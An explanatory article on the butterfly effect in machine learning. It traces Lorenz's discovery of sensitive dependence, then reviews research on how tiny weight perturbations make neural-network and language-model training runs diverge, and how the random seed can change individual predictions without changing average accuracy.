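# The butterfly effect in machine learning: how very small differences can produce large changes in model behaviour

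## What the butterfly effect is and where small differences enter a learning system

The butterfly effect is the tendency of some processes to turn a very small difference at the start into a large difference later. The name comes from meteorology. Edward Lorenz, a mathematician and weather researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in the late 1950s that a rounding error could produce entirely different weather in a simulated atmosphere. People now use the phrase for almost any small cause with a big consequence.

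In machine learning, the butterfly effect can mean that two training runs drift apart after a change in the last decimal place of one number, that a finished model's answer flips when a user alters one word, or that a few early clicks permanently shift what a recommendation system suggests. The three effects have different mechanisms, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. An Indian working paper on regulating AI also uses the phrase to argue against assessing risks in advance.

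### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Lorenz discovered the effect while trying to settle a dispute about forecasting. Some meteorologists held that linear regression on past weather could forecast as well as physical equations. Lorenz doubted this, and testing it required an artificial atmosphere that never repeated itself. He built one from twelve equations and ran it on a Royal McBee LGP-30, a computer with four kilobytes of storage that took about a minute to simulate a day.

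In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (1993) recalled that he wanted a closer look at part of a run, so he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, but when he compared the printouts he saw no sudden break. The runs agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several. The gap kept doubling about every four days until all resemblance disappeared in the second month. The printout showed only three decimals, but the machine had been calculating with more. According to the American Physical Society, the stored number was .506127 and Lorenz typed .506.

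Rounding to three decimals introduces an error of at most 0.0005. An error of that size, doubling every four days, reaches about 1 after eleven doublings, or 44 days.

Popular accounts, including the American Physical Society's, date the discovery to the winter of 1961. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan (2024), in *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961*, date it to 1959, which must be closer to the truth because Lorenz described the result at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960. A simpler model with three equations followed in 1961, along with a general argument. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed that when a system follows fixed laws, stays within bounds and never falls into a repeating pattern, its motion is ordinarily unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly can evolve into considerably different ones.

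Lorenz had been using a sea gull as his example of a small disturbance. Philip Merilees introduced the butterfly in 1972, when he was organising a conference session and could not reach Lorenz in time, so he submitted a title asking whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, left that question unanswered. He pointed out that if one flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and that the same is true of every other butterfly's flaps. He asked the narrower question of whether two weather situations that differ only by a butterfly's immediate influence will, given enough time, differ by as much as the presence of a tornado. Simulations had persuaded him that the atmosphere is unstable in this sense, but he did not know whether a disturbance as local as a wingbeat could spread through calm air or cross the equator.

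American Scientist's *Understanding the Butterfly Effect* (2017) notes that people often use the phrase to stress how important tiny events can be. This is nearly the opposite of Lorenz's point in the talk, since he argued that no single flap matters more than any other.

### Sensitive dependence, chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

Sensitive dependence is the property of a repeated process in which two almost identical starting states move far apart as the steps go on. In the standard case the gap, as long as it stays small, grows exponentially:

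d(t) = d(0)·e^(λt)

Here d(0) is the gap at the start, d(t) is the gap after t steps, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference grows (if λ is positive) or shrinks (if it is negative) per step. Solving for t gives the number of steps before the gap reaches some size D:

t = ln(D/d(0)) / λ

The time a small starting difference takes to become large depends on the logarithm of that difference, so more accurate measurement extends a forecast only a little. In the 1972 talk, Lorenz estimated that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days. Halving the observation errors would therefore extend a useful forecast by three days. The actual gain would be smaller, because errors in fine detail, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours and then cause errors in the broad pattern.

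Chaos is narrower than sensitive dependence, because it also requires a deterministic process that stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. In a deterministic process, the present state fixes the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) reports no consensus on a precise definition, though a positive Lyapunov exponent is the most popular criterion. It also gives an example of growing gaps without chaos, the rule x → 1.1x, which repeatedly multiplies a number by 1.1. Every gap grows by a tenth at each step, but the numbers only climb, so the result is not considered chaotic. A chaotic process stretches small gaps and also folds the values back into a limited range, so that neighbours keep separating and mixing.

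The logistic map x → 4x(1−x) does both. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another number between 0 and 1. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that its exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, for all but a countable set of starting values, which means that a small gap doubles per step on average. Take one run that starts at 0.2 and another that starts 10^-10 higher:

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
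|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1478 | 0.00000009 |
| 20 | 0.8200 | 0.8199 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.3203 | 0.2030 | 0.12 |
| 33 | 0.9899 | 0.3167 | 0.67 |

The two runs look identical for twenty steps. A gap of 10^-10 needs about 33 doublings to reach 1, the full width of the range, and by step 33 the runs are unrelated: knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. In Knill's own example, the runs start 10^-16 apart and the gap reaches 1 at step 53, so a millionfold gain in accuracy delays the divergence by twenty steps.

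The runs do still share the same long-run statistics. For almost any starting value, the long-run average of the logistic map is 0.5, and about a fifth of the values fall below 0.1. So chaos limits forecasts of a particular path but can leave averages predictable. Weather and climate differ in the same way. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a given day next July, but July can safely be expected to be warmer than January. Lorenz proposed in 1972 that tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur over the years, and at most change the order of events. He added that weekly average temperatures may be predictable further ahead than the weather pattern itself. Forecasters apply the same idea when they run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which it rains.

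### Training and text generation

A machine learning model is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training is the process that sets them. The program usually begins with random weights, applies the formula to a batch of examples, and measures how wrong the results are with a single number, the loss. For each weight it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. This is gradient descent, and for each weight w one step looks like this:

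new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. A random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The same seed and data should give the same model, but chips sometimes add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding. Engineers call this variation nondeterminism.

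Training therefore repeats one operation many times, as Lorenz's weather model did, but small gaps between runs do not always grow. For example, a model might have a single weight w, a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of (w² − 1)²/4, which is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. Each step then replaces w with 1.1w − 0.1w³. Near zero, the cubic term is tiny and w grows by about 10% per step. Runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart and finish at 1 and −1. Runs that start at 0.001 and 0.002 both finish at 1, so the gap between them vanishes. The first pair stays far apart, but the system is not chaotic, because every run settles at a fixed value.

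After training, the weights of most models stay fixed, and the formula runs once to turn an input into an output. Text generation repeats this computation. A language model receives the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for each possible next token. The program around it selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A token changed early on therefore becomes part of the input to every later step.

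### Four notions under one name

Lorenz found that small differences can grow over repeated steps. His example in the 1993 book is an old-fashioned pinball machine without flippers. Two balls leave a pin in slightly different directions, the angle between their paths can easily grow tenfold at each further pin, and soon one ball hits a pin that the other misses. But Lorenz notes that a real ball strikes perhaps seven pins before it stops, so a small enough difference never has time to become large, and a perfect example of chaos would need an endless machine. Training runs and generated texts also end, so an exponent that researchers measure on them is a growth rate over a limited stretch, and the word "chaos" applies to them only loosely.

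A single calculation can also greatly amplify a small change. Mathematicians call such a calculation ill-conditioned. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2 have the solution x = 2, y = 0. If the last number changes from 2 to 2.001, the solution becomes x = 1, y = 1. The equations describe nearly parallel lines, so a slight shift of one line moves the crossing point a long way. The response is a thousand times larger than the change but proportional to it, so half the change produces half the response. Lorenz does not count a system as chaotic if its response is proportional in this way. If a difference of one unit grows to a hundred, a difference of a hundredth grows only to one in a proportional system, while in a chaotic system it would also reach a hundred, but later.

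Path dependence is a lasting effect of the order or accidents of past events on where a system ends up. For example, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. It averages two-thirds if the first ball drawn is red and one-third if it is blue. Later draws have less effect, and the thousandth hardly matters. In a chaotic process, by contrast, a disturbance at step 1,000 grows just as well as one at step 1.

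Random outcomes can differ without a small initial difference to cause them. The result of one coin toss, for example, doesn't determine the next. Lorenz contrasts this with a pinball, whose launch determines its whole course. A chatbot that gives two answers to the same question may simply have sampled different tokens at random.

Two checks help distinguish nondeterminism, ill-conditioning and chaos. The first is to repeat the run with everything fixed, including the seed. If the result still varies, some of the difference comes from nondeterminism. The second is to halve the initial change. This roughly halves the effect in an ill-conditioned calculation, but in a chaotic process the effect still reaches full size, only slightly later (one step later for the logistic map).

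### Where a small difference can enter

The earliest place a small difference can enter a learning system is the starting weights. A different random seed changes all of them, and researchers have also tried changes as small as one bit in one weight. A difference in the tenth decimal place of a weight carries no information about the task, so any later difference in the model's behaviour must come from training itself.

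Small changes to the training data can affect a model in two ways. Swapping two examples may only nudge the training run onto a different path, as a rounding error might. But a handful of examples can also contain enough content to teach the model something, even if they are a small share of the data, and that effect should recur whatever the random seed.

The input to a trained model can differ by a word, a space or a few pixels. The weights are now fixed, so the size of the effect depends on how sharply the output changes around that input. When the model generates a long text, the difference can grow as it selects one token after another.

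The last way small differences can enter is through feedback after release. A video service that recommends videos based on past clicks, and then learns from the clicks on its recommendations, partly produces its own training data. An early accident can then reinforce itself, as it does in the urn. A model with fixed weights has no such feedback, at least until its developer trains the next version on text the model wrote.

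## Training runs that separate after a tiny change to the starting weights

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) set up two identical training runs, then changed one starting weight in one of them by the smallest amount the computer could store. The finished models differed about as much as two models trained from entirely different starting weights.

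### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen, at the University of Auckland, first asked which source of randomness makes repeated training runs differ. They trained ResNet-14, a small image-recognition network with 14 layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. The training program draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the pictures before each pass through the data (an epoch), and randomly crops or flips them. cuDNN, the software library that runs the calculations on the graphics chip, also adds some nondeterminism, which in one test changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

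The researchers tested four sources of randomness and three combinations of them. For each, they trained 100 models that differed only in that source or combination, 700 models in total. The amount of variation was similar in all seven groups, so noise from the chip had about as much effect as completely redrawing the starting weights. In every group, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points, and two models from the same group gave different answers on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test pictures.

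Summers and Dinneen then removed all the randomness and changed one bit in one weight of the first layer. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After one epoch, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 points after three, when one network scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By 500 epochs it had almost closed, with the altered network at 90.12% and the original at 90.0%.

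The networks remained different even though their final scores were similar. Across 100 runs, each with a one-bit change to a different randomly chosen weight, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures. The same effect appeared in a small language model and in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of pictures. It was weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly, where pairs disagreed on 0.30% of digits after a one-bit change and on 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied.

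The source of the noise makes very little difference because any change to a weight, even of one bit, starts the runs separating, and they end up about equally far apart. Redrawing all the weights had practically the same effect as flipping one bit. Training therefore doesn't behave like an ill-conditioned calculation, in which the response is proportional to the change and a fixed ratio can describe the amplification. Summers and Dinneen nevertheless express the amplification as a single ratio of output change to input change, about 260 million for accuracy.

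### Why networks with a single layer stay together

Summers and Dinneen found no such instability in linear models, which have only one layer. After a one-bit change, the training run stayed extremely close to the original, and all 100 finished models gave identical answers on every test picture. Adding a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) brought the instability back. With a fully connected hidden layer, pairs of models disagreed on 23.4% of the pictures.

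The reason lies in the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as a weight changes. Suppose that two runs see the same batches and differ by a tiny gap δ in one weight. If the curvature there is h and the learning rate is η, one step of gradient descent changes the gap to

new δ = (1 − ηh) × δ

When h is positive, the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and moderate steps bring the runs closer together. The gap grows in only two cases. Either h is negative, so that the loss curves downwards like the top of a hill and the runs roll away from each other, or h is greater than 2/η, so that each step overshoots the bottom of the bowl and lands further up the other side. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, prove the same condition for networks with many weights, where every direction has its own curvature.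 (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary form of training on random batches.)

The one-weight model from the previous section, with loss (w² − 1)²/4, has curvature 3w² − 1. At the hilltop, w = 0, the curvature is −1 and the gap between two runs grows. In the valleys, at w = 1 and w = −1, the curvature is 2, and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the gap by a fifth per step. The usual loss for a linear classifier has no hilltops, so with a suitable learning rate the gap does not grow. In a network with a hidden layer, the output depends on products of weights, which create both hilltops and separate valleys.

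### Perturbing one of two identical copies

The one-bit experiment alters a network before training begins. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, wanted to know how the sensitivity changes as training goes on. Their method, which they call spawn-and-perturb, has five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random ones or those of a pre-trained network.
2. Train the network for t steps.
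3. Copy it, and add a perturbation of size σ to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random crops and flips, and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

Without a perturbation, the two copies finish training identical, so any difference must come from step 3. σ is measured relative to the size of the starting weights, so σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1%. Some perturbations point in a random direction, and others point in the direction that one extra training step on another batch would have moved the weights.

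Their main measure of difference is the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ stand for the weights of the two finished networks, a blend of them has the weights αθ + (1 − α)θ′, where α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the corresponding blend of the two losses:

barrier = max over α of [ loss(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α·loss(θ) − (1 − α)·loss(θ′) ]

The researchers calculated this at eleven evenly spaced values of α. In the one-weight model, the loss is zero in both valleys and 0.25 halfway between them, so the barrier is 0.25 between two runs that finish in different valleys and zero between two that finish in the same one. Researchers call two networks linearly mode-connected when the barrier between them is close to zero, and usually take them to lie in the same valley, or basin, of the loss.

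Altıntaş and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-20, a slightly deeper relative of ResNet-14, on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training reliably produced large barriers. Perturbing a single weight at the same relative scale also did so, even though that change is smaller than hardware noise. The same small perturbations had far less effect after 0.5% of training (about 125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, of around 10%, produced any barrier. The direction of the perturbation mattered little at the start but did matter later.

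Two networks separated by a barrier may still have learned the same function, because the neurons in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the network's weights a long way but leaves its output unchanged. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this possibility by reordering the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, and they conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions. A better matching method might still find an order that removes the barriers, though the same kind of matching does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, the weights can also be changed in other ways without affecting the output, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*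 (2026) describes a procedure that takes these into account.

### Settings that make training steadier

Several choices reduced the barriers in the ResNet experiments. A wider network with fewer layers was the most stable. A longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, also helped. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, made training less stable. Altıntaş and colleagues report conflicting results for batch size and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In their main text, larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they report the opposite for both. Even a wide network with a tenfold longer warm-up had barriers when they perturbed it at the start of training.

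Summers and Dinneen had less success reducing the variation between runs by changing the training procedure. Switching the optimizer to Adam, limiting the size of the updates and training for between 50 and 2,000 epochs all failed to reduce it, and lowering the peak learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 slightly increased how often pairs of networks disagreed. Wider networks did agree more. Pairs of the narrowest networks disagreed on 40.8% of the pictures, while pairs of the widest, which were 64 times as wide, disagreed on 3.8%. However, the wider networks were also more accurate, and more accurate networks have fewer errors to disagree about.

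Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022) found in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* that a much lower learning rate can remove the sensitivity to rounding errors altogether. They multiplied each gradient (the list of slopes for all the weights) by an odd number such as 3 and divided the learning rate by the same number. Mathematically the two operations cancel, but on a computer they can change the last bit of the result. With every random seed fixed, this gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.16 points for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Using different random batches gave 0.17 points, although that disturbs the gradient more than 100 million times as much. The gap between the weights of two runs grew quickly at first and then levelled off, but below a certain learning rate it shrank from the beginning.

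The gap between runs stopped growing at lower learning rates, which suggests that overshooting had caused the growth. Sun and colleagues gave the runs with lower learning rates proportionally more steps, so that the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps stayed the same. If negative curvature were the cause, this change should make almost no difference, because many small steps down a hill separate two runs about as much as a few large ones. Overshooting, however, stops once the steps are short enough. Sun and colleagues attribute the growth to a learning rate that is too high for some of the weights some of the time. In their account, errors grow until the weights reach a region where the same learning rate is safe, which is why training does not break down. They call this a restrained instability.

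Herrmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion using much smaller networks, for which they could calculate every curvature at every step. Curvatures above 2/η were almost completely absent, and the gaps between runs grew because of negative curvature. Removing the directions with negative curvature from each update eliminated the source of the instability, but the networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. Removing the directions with positive curvature did little harm. They think negative curvature marks the directions in which the loss can still fall a long way, so removing those directions prevents a network from learning most of what it could. Both mechanisms may well operate in practice, in proportions that depend on the network and the learning rate.

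### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Developers often fine-tune a network that has already learned one task by training it further on another. Altıntaş and colleagues found this far more stable than training from random weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the picture collection, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of 0.00 when fine-tuning started from late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), but the barriers resembled those of ordinary training when it started from a checkpoint saved after 0.24% of the pre-training.

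More pre-training did not always lower the barriers for language models. The researchers fine-tuned published checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps into pre-training. On two of five language tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the final checkpoint had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, later checkpoints also led to higher barriers. The researchers suspect that a heavily pre-trained model fits its original data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

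Engineers care about these barriers because fine-tuned models with no barrier between them can be merged by blending their weights. Merging fails if the blend lands on a barrier. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a shared pre-trained starting point is the main reason merging works for large language models. Longer fine-tuning weakens this benefit. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barriers between fine-tuned language models rose with training time, but they stayed below 0.35 even for models that had badly overfitted their data. Those experiments used LoRA, a technique that restricts fine-tuning to a small set of possible changes, which probably kept the models close together.

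### Pre-training large language models

Repeating a frontier model's full pre-training to see whether the result differs would be extremely expensive, so the direct evidence comes from smaller models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At ten points in the run, they copied the model, changed the weights of one copy by about one part in 100,000, and continued training both copies on identical batches.

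The effect depended heavily on when the perturbation was made. After a perturbation at step 2,000 and another 200 steps of training, the two copies ranked different tokens as most probable in 35.7% of cases, although their loss on unseen text was nearly the same. In a comparison over 1,000 steps, copies that separated at step 2,000 differed in about 27% of cases, while copies that separated at step 4,000 differed in only 1% to 1.5%.

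Liu and colleagues used a variant of the Adam optimizer, which stores two running averages for every weight, one of recent slopes and one of their squares, and uses them to set the next step. Disturbing either average had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. Training from two checkpoints with identical weights can therefore still diverge if their stored averages differ.

Much of the contrast between checkpoints seems to come from the learning rate, which fell steadily after the warm-up. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.984 with the difference between the two copies' updates after 200 steps. The score that Liu and colleagues designed to detect sensitive moments had a correlation of only 0.640. The effect also varied between runs. With a third random seed, the most sensitive checkpoint showed only about a quarter of the separation seen with the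 other two seeds.

They repeated the experiment on OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, and say they found the same pattern, though the effect was much smaller. The copies disagreed on the most probable token in 2.27% of cases after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000. The models differ in their data and training recipe as well as in size, so we can't conclude from this comparison that larger models are less sensitive to such changes.

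Liu and colleagues also suppressed the effect in the small model. During the sensitive periods, they lowered the learning rate, weakened the optimizer's memory and capped the size of its updates. Disagreement on the most probable token fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, but the loss on unseen text rose from 3.92 to 4.03, so the model had learned less in the same number of steps. Choosing the periods by the size of the gradient worked just as well on this measure, with 0.76% disagreement.

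Other researchers have compared whole pre-training runs with different seeds, which change all the starting weights and the order of the data. Summers and Dinneen found that tiny perturbations eventually separate runs of image models as much as a new seed does. If the same is true of language models, comparing seeds indicates how far apart perturbed runs could end up. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) studied fifty runs, ten at each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Training followed much the same course in nearly all of them, but there were a few outliers. Two of the 410-million-weight runs had sudden spikes in their loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the next-token probabilities of these two finished models were much further than usual from those of the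 other seeds.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how the predictions of models trained with different random seeds differ over the course of training. At first, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. The models' predictions then converged sharply, diverged sharply, and finally began to converge again slowly. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. Evidently, runs can have very different weights and still move towards similar predictions, because they are all learning from the same text.

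### When the sensitivity fades

Altıntaş and colleagues saw the sensitivity drop within the first 0.5% of training. Four years earlier, Summers and Dinneen had looked for a sensitive early phase and had not found one. They trained their networks identically for a number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary. When they introduced the randomness after 50 of the 500 epochs, or 10% of training, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start. Introducing it later reduced the variation only gradually.

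Altıntaş and colleagues perturbed the weights once and then kept everything else identical, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training. Continuing noise should have the larger effect because it keeps pushing the runs apart. When Altıntaş and colleagues compared the two on the same kind of network, the barriers from a single perturbation were indeed no higher than those from continuing noise.

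But this can't be the whole explanation, because barriers also vanish early in training, while the noise continues. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network on the same batches up to some epoch and on different batches after that. If the split came late enough, the trained copies had no barrier between them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces this and notes that the split does not have to come very late in training.

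The choice of measure probably matters more. A barrier shows whether two networks lie in separate basins, but networks in the same basin can still differ. In the fine-tuning experiments with ResNet-50, for example, the final weights of the two copies were about 40 units apart even though the barrier was zero. *Flat oceans* (2026) describes small digit-recognition networks trained from a shared checkpoint with different batch orders. The loss stayed low on the line between most pairs, yet their outputs varied appreciably. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a single perturbation 40% of the way through training changed over a third of the model's top predictions but barely changed the loss.

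The two findings are compatible if a network's basin is settled very early in training but its answers on many individual pictures can still change much later. A network can classify an ambiguous picture either way without leaving its basin, and different answers on a few dozen such pictures are enough to shift accuracy on 10,000 test pictures by several tenths of a percentage point. This is an inference, because Summers and Dinneen did not measure barriers. They also used a peak learning rate four times as high as Altıntaş and colleagues did, which may have kept their networks sensitive for longer.

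### Whether training is chaotic

Gradient descent can be chaotic. With a learning rate of 2, the one-weight model replaces w with 3w − 2w³ at each step. Runs that start between −1.41 and 1.41 stay in that range, but almost none of them settle. A tiny gap between two runs triples per step on average, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of ln 3, or about 1.1.

In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa use a similar toy model to argue that chaos should be common at large learning rates. They also measure positive exponents in real networks at such rates. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) also describes a transition to chaos over a range of learning rates.

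Ordinary training does not meet the strict definition of chaos, partly because it ends. Engineers also usually lower the learning rate during training, so the weights move less and less. Each step uses a different batch and so applies a slightly different rule. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a full definition of chaos has further conditions, and they use the word only for sensitive dependence. The open question is whether small gaps between runs grow exponentially for at least part of training, as they do in Lorenz's weather model.

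In small networks, Herrmann and colleagues found that runs with slightly different starting weights separated exponentially at first. The Lyapunov exponents, which measure the rate of this separation, were positive early in training and then fell towards zero. Once the networks performed well, the distance between two runs grew roughly in proportion to time, with some random wandering. It was still growing when the experiments ended, long after accuracy had levelled off.

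In ResNet-20, however, Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training, and they write that other mechanisms must explain the rates they saw. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Herrmann and colleagues calculated how an infinitely small gap would grow and found exponential growth only at the beginning. Altıntaş and colleagues plotted actual gaps over the whole run, and the curves for perturbations of very different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. The smallest gaps must therefore have caught up with the largest very quickly, so there could have been a short burst of exponential growth before the part of the curve that they describe.

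The size of the perturbation also had little effect on how far apart the copies finished. In the fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.001% left them 39.4 units apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. This fits chaos much better than ill-conditioning. Yet these same pairs of networks had no barrier between them, so runs can separate in this way and still finish in the same basin.

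## Whether models that separated in training behave differently

In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, but two runs disagreed on about 10.7% of the test pictures. On ImageNet, twenty runs of an 18-layer network varied by only 0.10 points in accuracy, while pairs of them disagreed on 20.7% of the pictures.

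Two models with equal accuracy make the same number of mistakes, but not necessarily on the same pictures. The table shows one way two models could each classify 90% of 10,000 pictures correctly and still disagree as often as the CIFAR-10 networks did. The split in the table is invented, but its totals match these figures.

| Outcome | Pictures | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 8,500 | Yes |
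| Only model A right | 500 | No |
| Only model B right | 500 | No |
| Both wrong in the same way | 430 | Yes |
| Both wrong in different ways | 70 | No |

Each model gets 9,000 pictures right, and they disagree on 1,070. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of cases, so knowing their accuracy isn't enough to work out how often they disagree.

How much this matters depends on the use. It matters more to a loan applicant, who cares about one prediction, than to someone sorting a million holiday photos, who cares how many end up in the wrong album.

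### Why average accuracy barely depends on the seed

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argued that most differences in accuracy between runs are due to which pictures happen to be in the test set. The paper was first titled *Calibrated Chaos*, with a subtitle describing the variance as "harmless and inevitable", but the version published at ICLR 2024 has a more neutral title.

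Jordan collected the predictions of 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The luckiest run scored 1.4 points higher than the unluckiest, a gap researchers would normally take for a real improvement.

To test whether some random seeds are consistently better than others, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 pictures. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

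The reason is that the networks' mistakes on different pictures are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one particular picture and 60.7% recognised another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each run therefore resembles 10,000 tosses of biased coins, one per picture, and a few runs out of 60,000 will toss unusually well. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong and n is the number of pictures, independent mistakes would give

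variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Variances add, so the remainder is the square root of 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.03 points. Jordan's exact estimate is 0.033. The remainder is how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of pictures like those in the test set (the underlying distribution). A thousand runs on ImageNet gave nearly the same figure, 0.034.

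Jordan's argument that the variance is inevitable rests on calibration. A training procedure is calibrated if, among the examples that a share q of its runs label positive, a share q really are positive. Suppose there are only two classes. On the negative examples in this group, which make up 1 − q of it, a run is wrong with probability q. On the positive ones, which make up q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q. The error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability q is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging over n independent examples divides the variance by n:

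variance of accuracy ≈ error rate / 2n

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. It fitted 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. For more than two classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound.

Calibration also implies that two runs should disagree as often as a single run is wrong, since both have probability 2q(1 − q) for an example in this group. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks fit this well, with an error rate of 10.0% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. Their ImageNet networks had an error rate of 28.1% but disagreed on only 20.7% of pictures, so the runs shared more mistakes than calibration allows. This casts doubt on the formula, but not on the finding that the runs are almost equally good, because Jordan's estimate of that doesn't assume calibration.

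The finding holds only if training runs long enough. After four epochs, the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.52 points, so some networks really were better than others. The finding also fails when fine-tuning is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller one. Training several copies and keeping the best would help with the larger model, but with the smaller one it would mostly pick whichever copy got lucky on the test set.

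"Harmless" here refers only to average accuracy on data like the test data, not to the effect on individual cases or on different kinds of data.

### Individual decisions that depend on the seed

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that decide some individual cases differently. Jordan's networks are an example. Their average accuracies are nearly identical, but whether one of them recognises the picture that 36.2% get right depends only on the random seed. If models like these made decisions about people, a person's outcome could depend on the seed in the same way.

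In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the effect using data on American defendants whose risk of reoffending had been scored by a program called COMPAS. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of the defendants a different prediction. For 44% of all the defendants, the prediction depended on the choice among nearly equally accurate models.

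These figures show how much models' decisions can differ given the same data. They do not measure the butterfly effect, because the researchers used linear models, which do not separate after a tiny change to the starting weights, and deliberately searched for the models that conflicted most. In a neural network, the random seed can determine which of the possible sets of decisions the model makes, without anyone having chosen it.

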